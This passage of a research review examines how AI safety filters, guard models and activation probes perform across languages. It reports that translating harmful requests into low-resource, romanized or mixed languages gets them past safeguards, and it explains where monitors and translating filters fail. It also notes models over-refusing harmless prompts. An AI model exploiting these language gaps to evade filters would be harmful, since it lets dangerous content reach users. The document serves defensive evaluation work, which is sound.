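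Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* reports a similar case with harmful mixed-language prompts. The model Tiny Aya Global would have scored 96% safe on a simple safe-or-unsafe measure, although it refused only 66% of the prompts. Most of the difference came from confused answers, and a more capable model might either refuse those prompts or help with them.

Some researchers translate answers into English before grading them. *Minionese* (2026) did so because its judge, WildGuard, is less reliable in other languages. But the translation may soften or garble the answer. Translating also cannot fix a judge's difficulty with context. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a study in 28 languages in which language models struggled to recognize subtle harm such as microaggressions.

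A judge can perform almost as well in other languages as in English. In Al Sahili and colleagues' study, Gemma agreed with 88.7% of the original labels in English and between 85.2% and 88.4% in the 11 other languages. All of those languages have far more text online than Amharic, where HaloGuard's verifier failed almost completely, so the result is weak evidence about how judges perform in the languages with the largest reported gaps.

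### Answers cut off by a token limit

Researchers usually limit the length of a chat model's answer in tokens, and the same limit allows much less text in some scripts than in others. Al Sahili and colleagues set the limit at 768 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, one of their two models, uses about 1.25 tokens per character of Bengali script, so its Bengali answers were limited to roughly 610 characters. In English, where a token usually covers about four characters, the same limit allows around 3,000. A harmful answer that begins with general remarks may therefore be cut off in Bengali before it reaches dangerous details that could fit within the limit in English.

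Truncation makes non-English answers look less harmful, but it barely affects refusal rates, because a model usually refuses in its first sentences. In tests with 90 adversarial prompts, which wrap a harmful request in a long scenario such as role-play, refusals unexpectedly rose sharply in Bengali for both models and in Hindi for one.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Bengali | Refused in Hindi |
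|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 56.7% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.9% | 60.0% | 58.9% |

A test made up only of such prompts would make these models look safer in Bengali than in English. Al Sahili and colleagues think it more likely that the models are worse at following long role-play scenarios in languages other than English. Excluding refusals, answers also scored lower for harm in those languages than in English (51 compared with 73 out of 100 for Llama, and 55 compared with 73 for Qwen), although truncation may explain part of the drop.

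Llama refused fewer direct harmful requests in most of the other languages than in English. Qwen's refusal rate for these requests changed less, but it refused 13.0% to 23.7% of safe prompts in the other languages, compared with 6.4% in English. A single safety score that combined direct requests, adversarial prompts and safe prompts would have hidden these differences.

A test can also measure ability when it is meant to measure safety. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* discarded its copyright prompts because the model reproduced song lyrics in English but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba.

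### Rankings that change with the metric

The formula used to calculate bypass rates can change which model looks worst, even when the answers and grades stay the same. Migone calculated translation bypass rates for ten models in three ways, each meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine models changed rank.

The choice of denominator alone can change which model looks worse, as an invented example shows. Model A answers 70 of 100 requests safely in English, but answers 14 of those 70 unsafely after translation. Model B answers 90 of the same 100 safely in English, but answers 16 of those 90 unsafely after translation. As a share of the requests each model answered safely in English, A's rate is 20.0% and B's is 17.8%, so A looks worse. As a share of all 100 requests, the rates are 14% and 16%, so B looks worse.

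Yong, Menghini and Bach's 2023 study is widely cited for finding that translating requests into low-resource languages raised GPT-4's bypass rate from under 1% to 79%. The 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any of several low-resource languages, so it is higher than the rate in any one of them. It is still a sensible measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* compares the 79% with its own rate of 9.3% and suggests that safety training has improved. However, the 9.3% is an average over five languages. The 35 unsafe answers behind it could represent 8 to 35 of the 75 original requests, or 11% to 47%, if counted the way Yong and colleagues did. The models and prompts also differ, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

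### Tests written in the language itself

Tests translated from English leave out harms that the originals do not cover. Mustafa and Wu cite IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark with seven country-specific categories, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. Neither Llama Guard's harm categories nor the widely used MLCommons list includes them. A filter can therefore do well on a translated Indonesian test and still have no category for content that an Indonesian moderator would consider dangerous.

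The review recommends using data written by native speakers, developing harm categories locally, reporting results by language, and testing on dialects, mixed languages and realistic operating conditions. It also recommends measuring false positives as carefully as misses. Of the 27 safety benchmarks it covers, only five measured false positives systematically and seven did not measure them at all.

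One of the five offers a rare measurement of perplexity filters, which block improbable text. They blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries in mixed languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* found a milder form of overblocking in OpenAI's chat model gpt-oss, which almost never gave harmful answers but refused many harmless requests in every language.

The evidence that native-written tests find more failures is less clear. FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark built around local values, drew unsafe answers from ChatGPT 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two other Chinese benchmarks. But FLAMES also uses more adversarial wording, so its cultural content may account for only part of the difference. Native-written tests also have sampling problems. About two-thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, an Arabic test set, came from Egypt, and AfriHate, which covers 15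 African languages, has fewer than 200 examples of hate speech for some of them.

Native-written tests are also harder to compare across languages, because their topics may differ. Matched translations hold the topic constant but omit local harms. Mustafa and Wu recommend combining the two methods. Matched translations are better for measuring the gap between languages, while native text is better for estimating the error rates that speakers of one language will encounter.

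The scores given to the 37 benchmarks are approximate. When a second reviewer rescored 12 of them, the two reviewers agreed exactly in 51% of cases and were within one point, on a three-point scale, in 92%.

### When the policy changes language

Some guard models read the operator's policy along with the text, so the language of the policy may affect the verdict. Mozilla.ai tested this in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, using 30 asylum-related questions, each in English and Farsi. Three chat models each answered all 60, and three filters judged every answer once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi. Two filters scored the answers on a five-point scale, and the third gave a pass or fail. The table shows how many of each model's 60 answers received a different pass-or-fail verdict, or a score at least two points apart, when only the policy's language changed.

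| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers | GPT-4o's answers | Mistral Small's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Glider | 22 | 24 | 32 |
| GPT-5-nano, average of three runs | 6 | 8 | 13 |

Glider's scores shifted substantially for 37% to 53% of the answers. Mozilla.ai ran Glider only once, so random variation could account for some of the changes. In the published pass-or-fail results, GPT-5-nano marked 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers as failing under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi one. The human evaluator marked none of them as failing.

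FlowJudge looks the most consistent, but it gave high scores to nearly everything. The human evaluator, one of the authors and fluent in Farsi, rated Mistral Small's answers lower in Farsi (3.55 out of 5) than in English (4.10). Under the English policy, FlowJudge rated them higher in Farsi (4.65) than in English (4.20). The Farsi answers were apparently worse, but FlowJudge's scores did not reflect this. Equal scores in two languages therefore indicate fairness only if the texts are equally good.

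With 30 questions and one human evaluator, the test is too small to give reliable error rates for Farsi. It also measured whether answers were accurate, practical and respectful, which is broader than harm. But it shows that an operator who translates a policy should retest the filter, even if the filter and the texts it checks stay the same.

### Who reports error rates by language

Researchers often publish results by language, but seldom for both kinds of error. Mustafa and Wu gave 19 of the 27 safety benchmarks full marks for reporting by language, but only three of those 19 also got full marks for measuring false positives.

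Developers of guard models often claim support for more languages than they test. DuoGuard's developers claim 29 but evaluated it in four, according to the same review. HaloGuard's developers tagged every training example with its language but published error rates only for groups of languages. African languages make up 8.4% of HaloGuard's training data, but the published results have no row for them.

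Outside testers have found some differences too large for the problems described above to explain. RabakBench, a benchmark from Singapore, tested 13 commercial and open filters on languages used there. WildGuard had an F1 of 78.9 out of 100 on Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.3 on Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.5 on Singlish and 0.06 on Chinese. Scores that close to zero almost certainly mean the filters caught almost none of the harmful text. A few percent of wrong labels or softened translations could not produce differences this large, though they could easily produce or erase a gap of three or four points.

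Some developers report their chat models' refusal rates by language in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. Those rates help in judging the chat model but don't measure the separate filter's errors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that English-only tests may understate a model's dangerous abilities when the relevant knowledge is mainly available in other languages.

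### The European Union's reporting duty

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some companies to report the accuracy of their automated moderation by language. Article 15 requires online intermediaries, except small firms, to publish reports that describe their automated moderation and give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Article 42 requires very large online platforms, which the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report at least every six months and to break these indicators down by each official language of the member states.

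The duty fits social networks much better than AI chatbots. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and disseminates it to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot is not public. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a very large search engine, but Article 42 requires the breakdown by language only from platforms. The Act also defines content moderation as covering material that users provide, so it is doubtful that an output filter's decisions about a model's own answers would count.

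Even for social networks, the required figures may not reveal both error rates, because neither article specifies how to calculate accuracy. A platform that counted only decisions reversed on appeal would include false positives that users had contested, but no misses. The breakdown also excludes languages that are not official in any member state, such as Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian, although millions of EU residents speak them.

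## Whether filters fail to recognise harm or set the threshold wrongly

A filter that misses many harmful requests in Swahili may be scoring all Swahili text too low while still ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, or it may be giving both similar scores. The operator can fix the first fault by lowering the threshold for Swahili, without retraining the filter. This won't fix the second, because any threshold that catches most of the harmful requests will also block many harmless ones.

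The following invented scores show the difference. The filter blocks text that scores above 0.5.

| | Scores of harmful texts | Scores of harmless texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Language A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Language B | 0.45, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.67 |

The filter misses every harmful text in both A and B. In A, lowering the threshold to 0.25 removes all the errors. In B, a threshold low enough to catch all three harmful texts also blocks two of the three harmless ones. AUC distinguishes the two cases because it depends only on how often a harmful text scores higher than a harmless one. In B, the harmful text scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67 at any threshold.

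### Reading harm from a model's activations

Most of the evidence on this question comes from studies of chat models' internal computations. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a classifier that scores a text with a weighted sum of one layer's activations, like the last step of a guard model. Researchers train the weights on labelled harmful and harmless examples and leave the model unchanged. If the probe then separates new examples well, the activations contain information that distinguishes harmful from harmless text, whether or not the model uses it.

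The simplest probe needs only two averages:

Direction = average activations for harmful prompts − average activations for harmless prompts, scaled to length 1

Score = activations · direction

Suppose each prompt had only two activations, with averages of (3, 4) for harmful prompts and (0, 0) for harmless ones. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activations of (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

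*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that researchers first used probes to study what models had learned and later adapted them as safety monitors. Probes add little computation because they reuse activations, the numbers that the chat model has already computed. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) describes one such filter, a harm classifier trained on activations chosen because they were similar across languages.

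### Evidence that the information survives

An early explanation for unsafe answers outside English was that models mixed up harmful and harmless prompts. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts into 13 languages and found that harmful and harmless prompts were often poorly separated in the models' activations.

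*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* measured this in Qwen2.5-14B with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means the two groups are tight and distinct, and 0 means they overlap. The score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir.

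A low silhouette score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because variation in topic and wording can make two groups of prompts look mixed even if the groups differ consistently along one direction.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto looked for such a direction in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026). They tested three chat models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They refused about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages.

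The researchers calculated a single direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, including some in which the models rarely refused. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages tended to score higher than harmless ones but lower than harmful prompts in high-resource languages, much as in language A above. When the researchers raised the activations along this direction, the models refused more often in low-resource languages, although this took a larger increase than in high-resource languages. Bin Safi found a similar gap with romanized requests. Models could often identify what these requests meant without acting on it.

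### Calibration with 64 examples

Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier that scores a prompt along ten directions derived from the high-resource languages and combines the scores into one. They trained one version on 4,000 prompts in those languages and another on the same prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones in the target language. As the chat model answered, their method strengthened the harm direction for prompts the classifier labelled harmful and removed it for the rest.

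The table gives average refusal rates over the six low-resource languages, calculated from the published results for each language.

| Model and prompts | Unmodified model | Classifier without target-language examples | Classifier with 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harmful | 28.8% | 55.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen, harmless | 13.5% | 16.4% | 20.2% |
| Gemma, harmful | 70.3% | 84.3% | 90.8% |
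| Gemma, harmless | 10.1% | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| Llama, harmful | 32.5% | 24.3% | 48.0% |
| Llama, harmless | 5.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% |

Qwen and Gemma gained most of their improvement without any examples in the target language. Llama needed these examples, and without them it refused fewer harmful prompts than before. Adding the examples widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts in every one of the 18 combinations of model and language except Qwen in Yoruba.

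The classifier was also trained on the 64 examples, so this gain did not come from the threshold alone. In a simpler experiment that comes closer to isolating the threshold, the researchers kept the single high-resource direction fixed and used target-language examples only to choose its threshold. One or two examples of each kind often improved the F1 score.

The classifier would work better as a filter than the refusal rates suggest, because a filter can block a request even when the chat model would not refuse it. With the 64 examples, the classifier missed 15.4% of harmful prompts for Qwen, 9.4% for Gemma and 32.2% for Llama. The gap between detection and refusal was largest for Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful prompts but the model refused only 32.2%, even after the intervention.

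### Probes trained in each language

*Minionese* is a stricter test in one respect, because its harmless prompts resemble its harmful ones. The researchers took 385 harmful English prompts and made a harmless version of each by replacing the harmful phrase, keeping the sentence structure and length. They translated both versions and trained probes on each language separately. The 18 languages fall into four tiers:

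| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese |

In the first three tiers, the probes' AUC was at least 0.85 for all three chat models. Qwen2.5 7B complied with 96% of the harmful requests in Swahili, even though a probe could distinguish most of them from harmless ones. The probes did worse in Tier 4, and in Yoruba and Zulu they fell close to chance in the models' later layers. Changing the threshold could not fix a filter that relied on those layers in these two languages.

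The Yoruba result seems to conflict with Aziz and colleagues' finding that Yoruba remained well above chance, possibly because they measured activations in earlier layers (for example, layer 10 of Llama's 32), whereas the collapse in *Minionese* was in later ones. The choice of harmless prompts may also matter.

A probe could use shortcuts to separate even some of the matched prompts. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a letter inciting violence and the harmless one asks for a letter encouraging peace. A probe could separate these by detecting words for violence, without distinguishing harmful requests about violence from legitimate ones.

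### Why easy harmless examples flatter a probe

Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions used to train chat models, and their harmful prompts from collections of requests for help with crimes and other harm. The two groups differ in subject, vocabulary and length, so a probe can separate them without recognizing harm.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, measured the effect of such shortcuts in English. He trained probes for five language models on harmful requests and Alpaca instructions. Their AUC was 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. The requests in a pair can share much of their vocabulary, as with deploying malicious software and analysing it during an authorized investigation.

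A classifier that used only word frequencies did almost as well as the probes on the broad test, with an AUC of 0.976, but its AUC on the matched pairs was 0.535.

At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Choosing new thresholds on matched pairs still left an average error rate of 23% to 33%, counting misses and false positives equally. As with language B, moving the threshold could not fully fix these probes. However, when Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs for three of the models, AUC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. The activations therefore contained the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but the original probes had learned a cruder one.

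The same weakness affects Aziz and colleagues' tests on other data. Their best Gemma classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on MultiJail and 90.2% on IndoSafety. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of harmful and harmless prompts classified correctly. In both tests, the researchers paired the harmful prompts with harmless ones from Alpaca. The results therefore show that the classifiers can handle new kinds of harmful text, but don't show whether they can handle harmless text that looks harmful.

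### Separation with harder examples

Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that the evidence for intact separation depends on these easy examples. Using two chat models, they trained probes only on English and tested them on English and nine other languages.

The easy test combined harmful requests with Alpaca instructions. The hard test used XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.688 on the easy test and 0.534 on the hard one. The table shows the probes' AUC.

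| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, easy | Qwen2.5 7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Vietnamese | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Chinese | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
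| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Results in Swahili look almost as good as in English on easy examples, but on hard ones a harmful Swahili prompt scores below a harmless one more than 20% of the time, and the Amharic result is close to chance. For Qwen, the average drop from the easy test to the hard one was 0.017 in the three high-resource languages, 0.042 in the three medium-resource ones and 0.276 in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic.

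Poor translation is one possible cause of the fall in AUC. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched the originals about equally well, but Qwen's AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

The check compares sequences of letters, so it can miss a change in meaning. Some of XSTest's harmless prompts depend on an English double meaning, such as "killing" a computer process. If a translation uses the word for killing a person, the prompt may become harmful or nonsensical and still translate back into the original English.

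Long token sequences may also contribute. Resource level still predicted the size of the drop after the researchers corrected for translation quality, but not clearly after they also corrected for tokens per word. With only nine languages, they could not separate the effects of resource level and tokens per word. Token counts do not seem to be the whole explanation, because Qwen's tokenizer splits Hindi about as finely as Amharic, but AUC fell by only 0.07 in Hindi and by 0.42 in Amharic.

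Balani and Panda conclude that the models' representation of harm deteriorates in low-resource languages. Their results do not fully establish this, because the probes were trained only on English. A low AUC in Amharic shows that the distinction learned from English transfers poorly, but the activations may still contain the information. A probe trained on hard Amharic examples might recover it, as Schwarz's retrained probes did in English. The easy and hard tests also use different harmful prompts, so the harmless prompts may not account for the whole drop.

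### Where the studies overlap

A fourth study also found poor transfer from English. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in four African languages with the same difference in English. They measured how much of the English difference remained:

Share retained = (difference in the other language · difference in English) ÷ (difference in English · difference in English)

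A result of 100% would mean that the harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are when written in English. The result was below 10% for most combinations of language and model. For literal translations into Swahili, it was 27.3% in Llama and −7.4% in Mistral. The negative value means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones.

A small share does not rule out good separation. If scores vary little within each group, even a small difference can rank the prompts correctly. The information may also lie in a direction other than the English one. Native speakers corrected the translations in this study, so crude machine translation is a less likely explanation than in the other studies.

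| Study | Low-resource languages | Languages used to find the harm direction or train the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala | Ten high-resource languages |
| *Minionese* | Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese | Each language separately |
| Balani and Panda | Swahili, Amharic, Telugu | English |
| Oppong and colleagues | Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Twi | English |

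Swahili is the only low-resource language in all four studies, although *Minionese* places it in its third tier. The Swahili results are compatible with each other. Probes trained on Swahili separated prompts that differed by a phrase, while probes trained on English did much worse on prompts that only sounded dangerous. Some of the information about harm is present, but a filter tuned mainly on English would not use it well.

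The evidence on Amharic is more mixed, with good separation of harmful from harmless prompts on easy examples and almost none on hard ones. Training a probe on hard Amharic examples would show whether the information is missing or just arranged differently than in English, but none of the four studies did this. For Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, the only evidence comes from easy harmless prompts.

### From chat models to separate filters

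These studies examined chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but many guard models are built from similar models, as Llama Guard 3 was from Llama 3.1 8B. If the underlying model represents harm poorly in a language, the filter starts with the same weakness. Further training can strengthen or weaken the separation between harmful and harmless text, so the filter's AUC can differ from a probe's AUC on the original model.

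Even a filter with a high AUC may miss many harmful texts when its false positive rate is kept low. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUC of 0.99 catches 95% of harmful texts at a false positive rate of 5%, while one with an AUC of 0.85 catches only 43%.

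The same assumption makes it possible to estimate a filter's AUC from its two published error rates. If *M* is the miss rate and *F* the false positive rate, then:

AUC ≈ Φ([*z*(1 − *M*) − *z*(*F*)] ÷ √2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and *z* is its inverse. The table applies the formula to error rates from earlier sections.

| Filter | Text | Miss rate | False positive rate | Estimated AUC |
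|---|---|---|---|---|

| HaloGuard 0.8B | Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% | 0.98 |
| HaloGuard 0.8B | Indic group | 5.8% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| HaloGuard 0.8B | Southeast Asian group | 8.7% | 62.7% | 0.77 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Bangla script | 32.7% | 2.3% | 0.96 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Romanized Bangla | 60.4% | 5.6% | 0.83 |
| IndicGuard | Bangla script | 30.3% | 10.6% | 0.89 |
| IndicGuard | Romanized Bangla | 62.9% | 4.7% | 0.83 |
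| Llama Guard 3 8B | Bangla script | 57.3% | 1.0% | 0.94 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Romanized Bangla | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.72 |

The estimates are rough, especially for Bangla, where most of the harmless prompts were easy customer complaints. They suggest that every filter whose errors changed substantially became worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. For HaloGuard's Indic and Southeast Asian groups and PolyGuard's romanized Bangla, this conclusion does not depend on assuming that scores follow bell curves. HaloGuard's error rates were both higher in those groups than in its Chinese, Japanese and Korean group, and PolyGuard's were both higher in romanized Bangla than in Bangla script. A change in threshold alone cannot raise both error rates.

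IndicGuard's errors on romanized text are closer to a threshold problem. Romanization more than doubled its miss rate but halved its false positive rate, so its scores fell for both harmful and harmless text. A lower threshold for romanized text would catch some of the harmful requests it missed. Its estimated AUC fell only from 0.89 to 0.83, whereas Llama Guard 3's fell from 0.94 to 0.72.

*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the errors in its two weakest groups to having few training examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless text. This explanation would fit Balani and Panda's results, in which separation failed mainly on harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. However, HaloGuard's European group did much better with fewer such training examples.

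Adjusting the threshold also helps less when a filter's errors are uneven within a language. If a filter has gaps on specific prompts, like those Zhang and colleagues found in chat models, lowering its threshold enough to catch those prompts could block many harmless texts on other subjects.

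## Training on more languages and translating before filtering

Developers can lower both error rates at once only by making harmful and harmless text easier to tell apart, which changing the threshold cannot do. They can translate each text into English and filter the translation, or train the filter on more languages.

### A request's path through a translating filter

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a filter that covers 132 languages and translates text into English before classifying it. Language identification software splits the text into sentences or short runs of words, guesses the language of each piece and groups neighbouring pieces in the same language. A translation model then translates any text that isn't in English. The classifier, a language model with 3 billion parameters, writes a few sentences of reasoning and then labels the text safe or unsafe.

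The filter still translates text when its language-identification software confuses Hindi with Nepali, but text mistaken for English skips translation. Romanized text is more likely to be mistaken for English because it uses the same letters. Code-mixing within a sentence is also a problem, since the software assigns one language to text that contains two.

The translation model can make worse mistakes. One test message in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, said that the villagers were suffering and asked how to burn down local government offices. The translation began with a remark about the Gaza Strip, turned the arson into a plan to relocate an office, and added that someone could intentionally damage a building's foundations. The classifier correctly labelled the translation unsafe, but only because it mentioned damage to the foundations. A similar error could remove the harm from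 another request or add harm to a harmless one.

Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that their translation model loses slang and misses harm specific to a culture. If it turns a local insult into a neutral English phrase, even a perfect English classifier will let the insult through. They suspected that translation models had been trained on little harmful text, so they trained theirs further on a million translated examples that included such text. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 22.6 to 39.7 in languages it already supported and from 3.6 to 19.1 in the others.

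A chat model used as the translator may also refuse to translate a harmful request, as ChatGPT did for SafetyBench's developers. If the system doesn't recognize the refusal, the classifier receives that harmless English text instead of a translation and lets the original request through.

The filter was 97.2% accurate on 500 English texts, but only 70.4% accurate on translations of those texts into 132 languages. The classifier was the same in both tests, so nearly all the extra errors must come from language identification and translation, including Google's translation of the test texts from English.

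A better English classifier would do little to reduce these errors. Let *t* be the share of harmful requests that are still recognizably harmful after translation, *M* the classifier's miss rate in English and *F* its false positive rate. If the remaining requests look like ordinary harmless text, then:

Miss rate = *t* × *M* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *F*)

With invented values of *t* = 75%, *M* = 5% and *F* = 2%, the miss rate is 28%. Cutting *M* to 1% lowers the miss rate only to 25%.

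X-Guard, which translates text before filtering it, was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 8B in Hindi (85.0% vs. 72.8%), Thai (81.0% vs. 75.0%), German and Portuguese, but less accurate in French (70.4% vs. 87.2%), Spanish (70.8% vs. 80.6%) and Italian. A general shortage of text can't explain the poor results in French and Spanish. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to translation failures, and think that expanding the translation model from about 50 languages to 132 probably weakened it.

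The main results include no false positive rate or timings. Some delay is unavoidable because the classifier has to wait for the translation and then write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The delay would matter most in an output filter, which would have to hold back parts of the chat model's answer while it translated them.

### How PolyGuard's developers built its training data

PolyGuard does not need text translated before filtering, because Kumar and colleagues used translation to produce its training data. They used the translation model TowerInstruct for the nine languages it handled well and another model, NLLB, for the rest. They had GPT-4o rate each model's translations of 1,725 prompts. In Chinese, GPT-4o rated 1,202 of TowerInstruct's translations entirely correct, compared with 636 of NLLB's. In Hindi, which TowerInstruct does not support, it rated 1,691 of TowerInstruct's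 translations bad, compared with 69 of NLLB's.

People then checked 50 items in each of the 16 languages other than English, with three people per item. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average. They agreed only moderately on which texts were harmful (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the majority label for a translation nearly always matched the one for its English original (0.94), which suggests that translation rarely changed whether people considered a text harmful.

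The same people labelled both versions of each item in this check, which may have encouraged them to give matching labels. The check also used only 50 items per language. No majority label changed in French, but with a sample that small, the share of labels that change in the full data could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

PolyGuard's training data also includes about 430,000 examples from real conversations in several languages. GPT-4o labelled these examples. Kumar and colleagues trained versions on translated text, real conversations or both. The table shows results for the version built on Qwen2.5 7B.

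| Training data | Average F1 on PolyGuard's translated test set | Average share of harmful text caught in eight other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85.0 | 79.8% |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 82.3% |
| Both | 83.8 | 81.3% |

Training on translations improved results a lot on a translated test but slightly worsened them on the other collections. A test made of translated prompts can therefore overstate how much translated training data would help real users.

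PolyGuard had an F1 of 87.1 at detecting harmful requests in its own test set, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. This advantage is partly because the test set comes from the same English dataset as most of PolyGuard's training data. On XSafety, using one of two sets of labels, PolyGuard's F1 was 72.1 in English and 35.3 in the other languages.

Training on a language did not guarantee good results on text its speakers wrote. PolyGuard missed 54% of toxic tweets in Thai, one of the 17 languages it was trained on, and 35% of toxic texts in Ukrainian, which it was not trained on. The comparison is rough because some of the Thai tweets may be offensive without being harmful by PolyGuard's definition.

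Kumar and colleagues report F1 scores and the share of harmful text caught, but no false positive rate. A filter can have a high F1 score and still flag a lot of harmless text. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, the smaller HaloGuard has an F1 score of 86.1 on PolyGuard's test set, only a point below PolyGuard, despite an average false positive rate of 23.9% on what appears to be the same test.

### Checking translations of harmful text

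HaloGuard's developers used four large language models to translate training examples into 46 languages. To stop the models from turning slang into formal prose, they had each model describe the original's tone before translating. They also screened the translations for three faults.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a Swahili refusal that entered the data as a translation because the software looked only for English refusal phrases. If such a refusal is stored as a harmful request, the filter learns to treat polite Swahili apologies as harmful. The developers now turn each translation into a vector and measure its similarity to the vectors of 16 standard refusals. Refusals scored 0.85 to 0.95 and genuine translations 0.40 to 0.61, so a cutoff of 0.72 separated them.

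When a model refuses to translate an example and the refusal is deleted, that example is missing from the translated data. This typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in a language, and more in low-resource languages. It removed few harmless examples.

The second fault was repetition, which affected more than 27% of one model's Yoruba output. The developers discard a translation of eight or more words if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct, or if any pair of adjacent words occurs at least four times. In a trial, the rule rejected no good translations in Tamil, Czech or Greek.

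The third fault was softening, in which a translation reads well but no longer asks for anything harmful. A second language model checks for this by comparing each harmful request with its translation. This check rejected 29 of 30 accurate translations in the Amharic trial, and the developers then turned it off for three African languages.

Turning the checker off was reasonable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 translations are faulty and the checker rejects 29 of every 30, good or bad. About 30 good translations and 3 faulty ones remain, so the share of faulty translations is still about 10%, but nearly all the data is gone.

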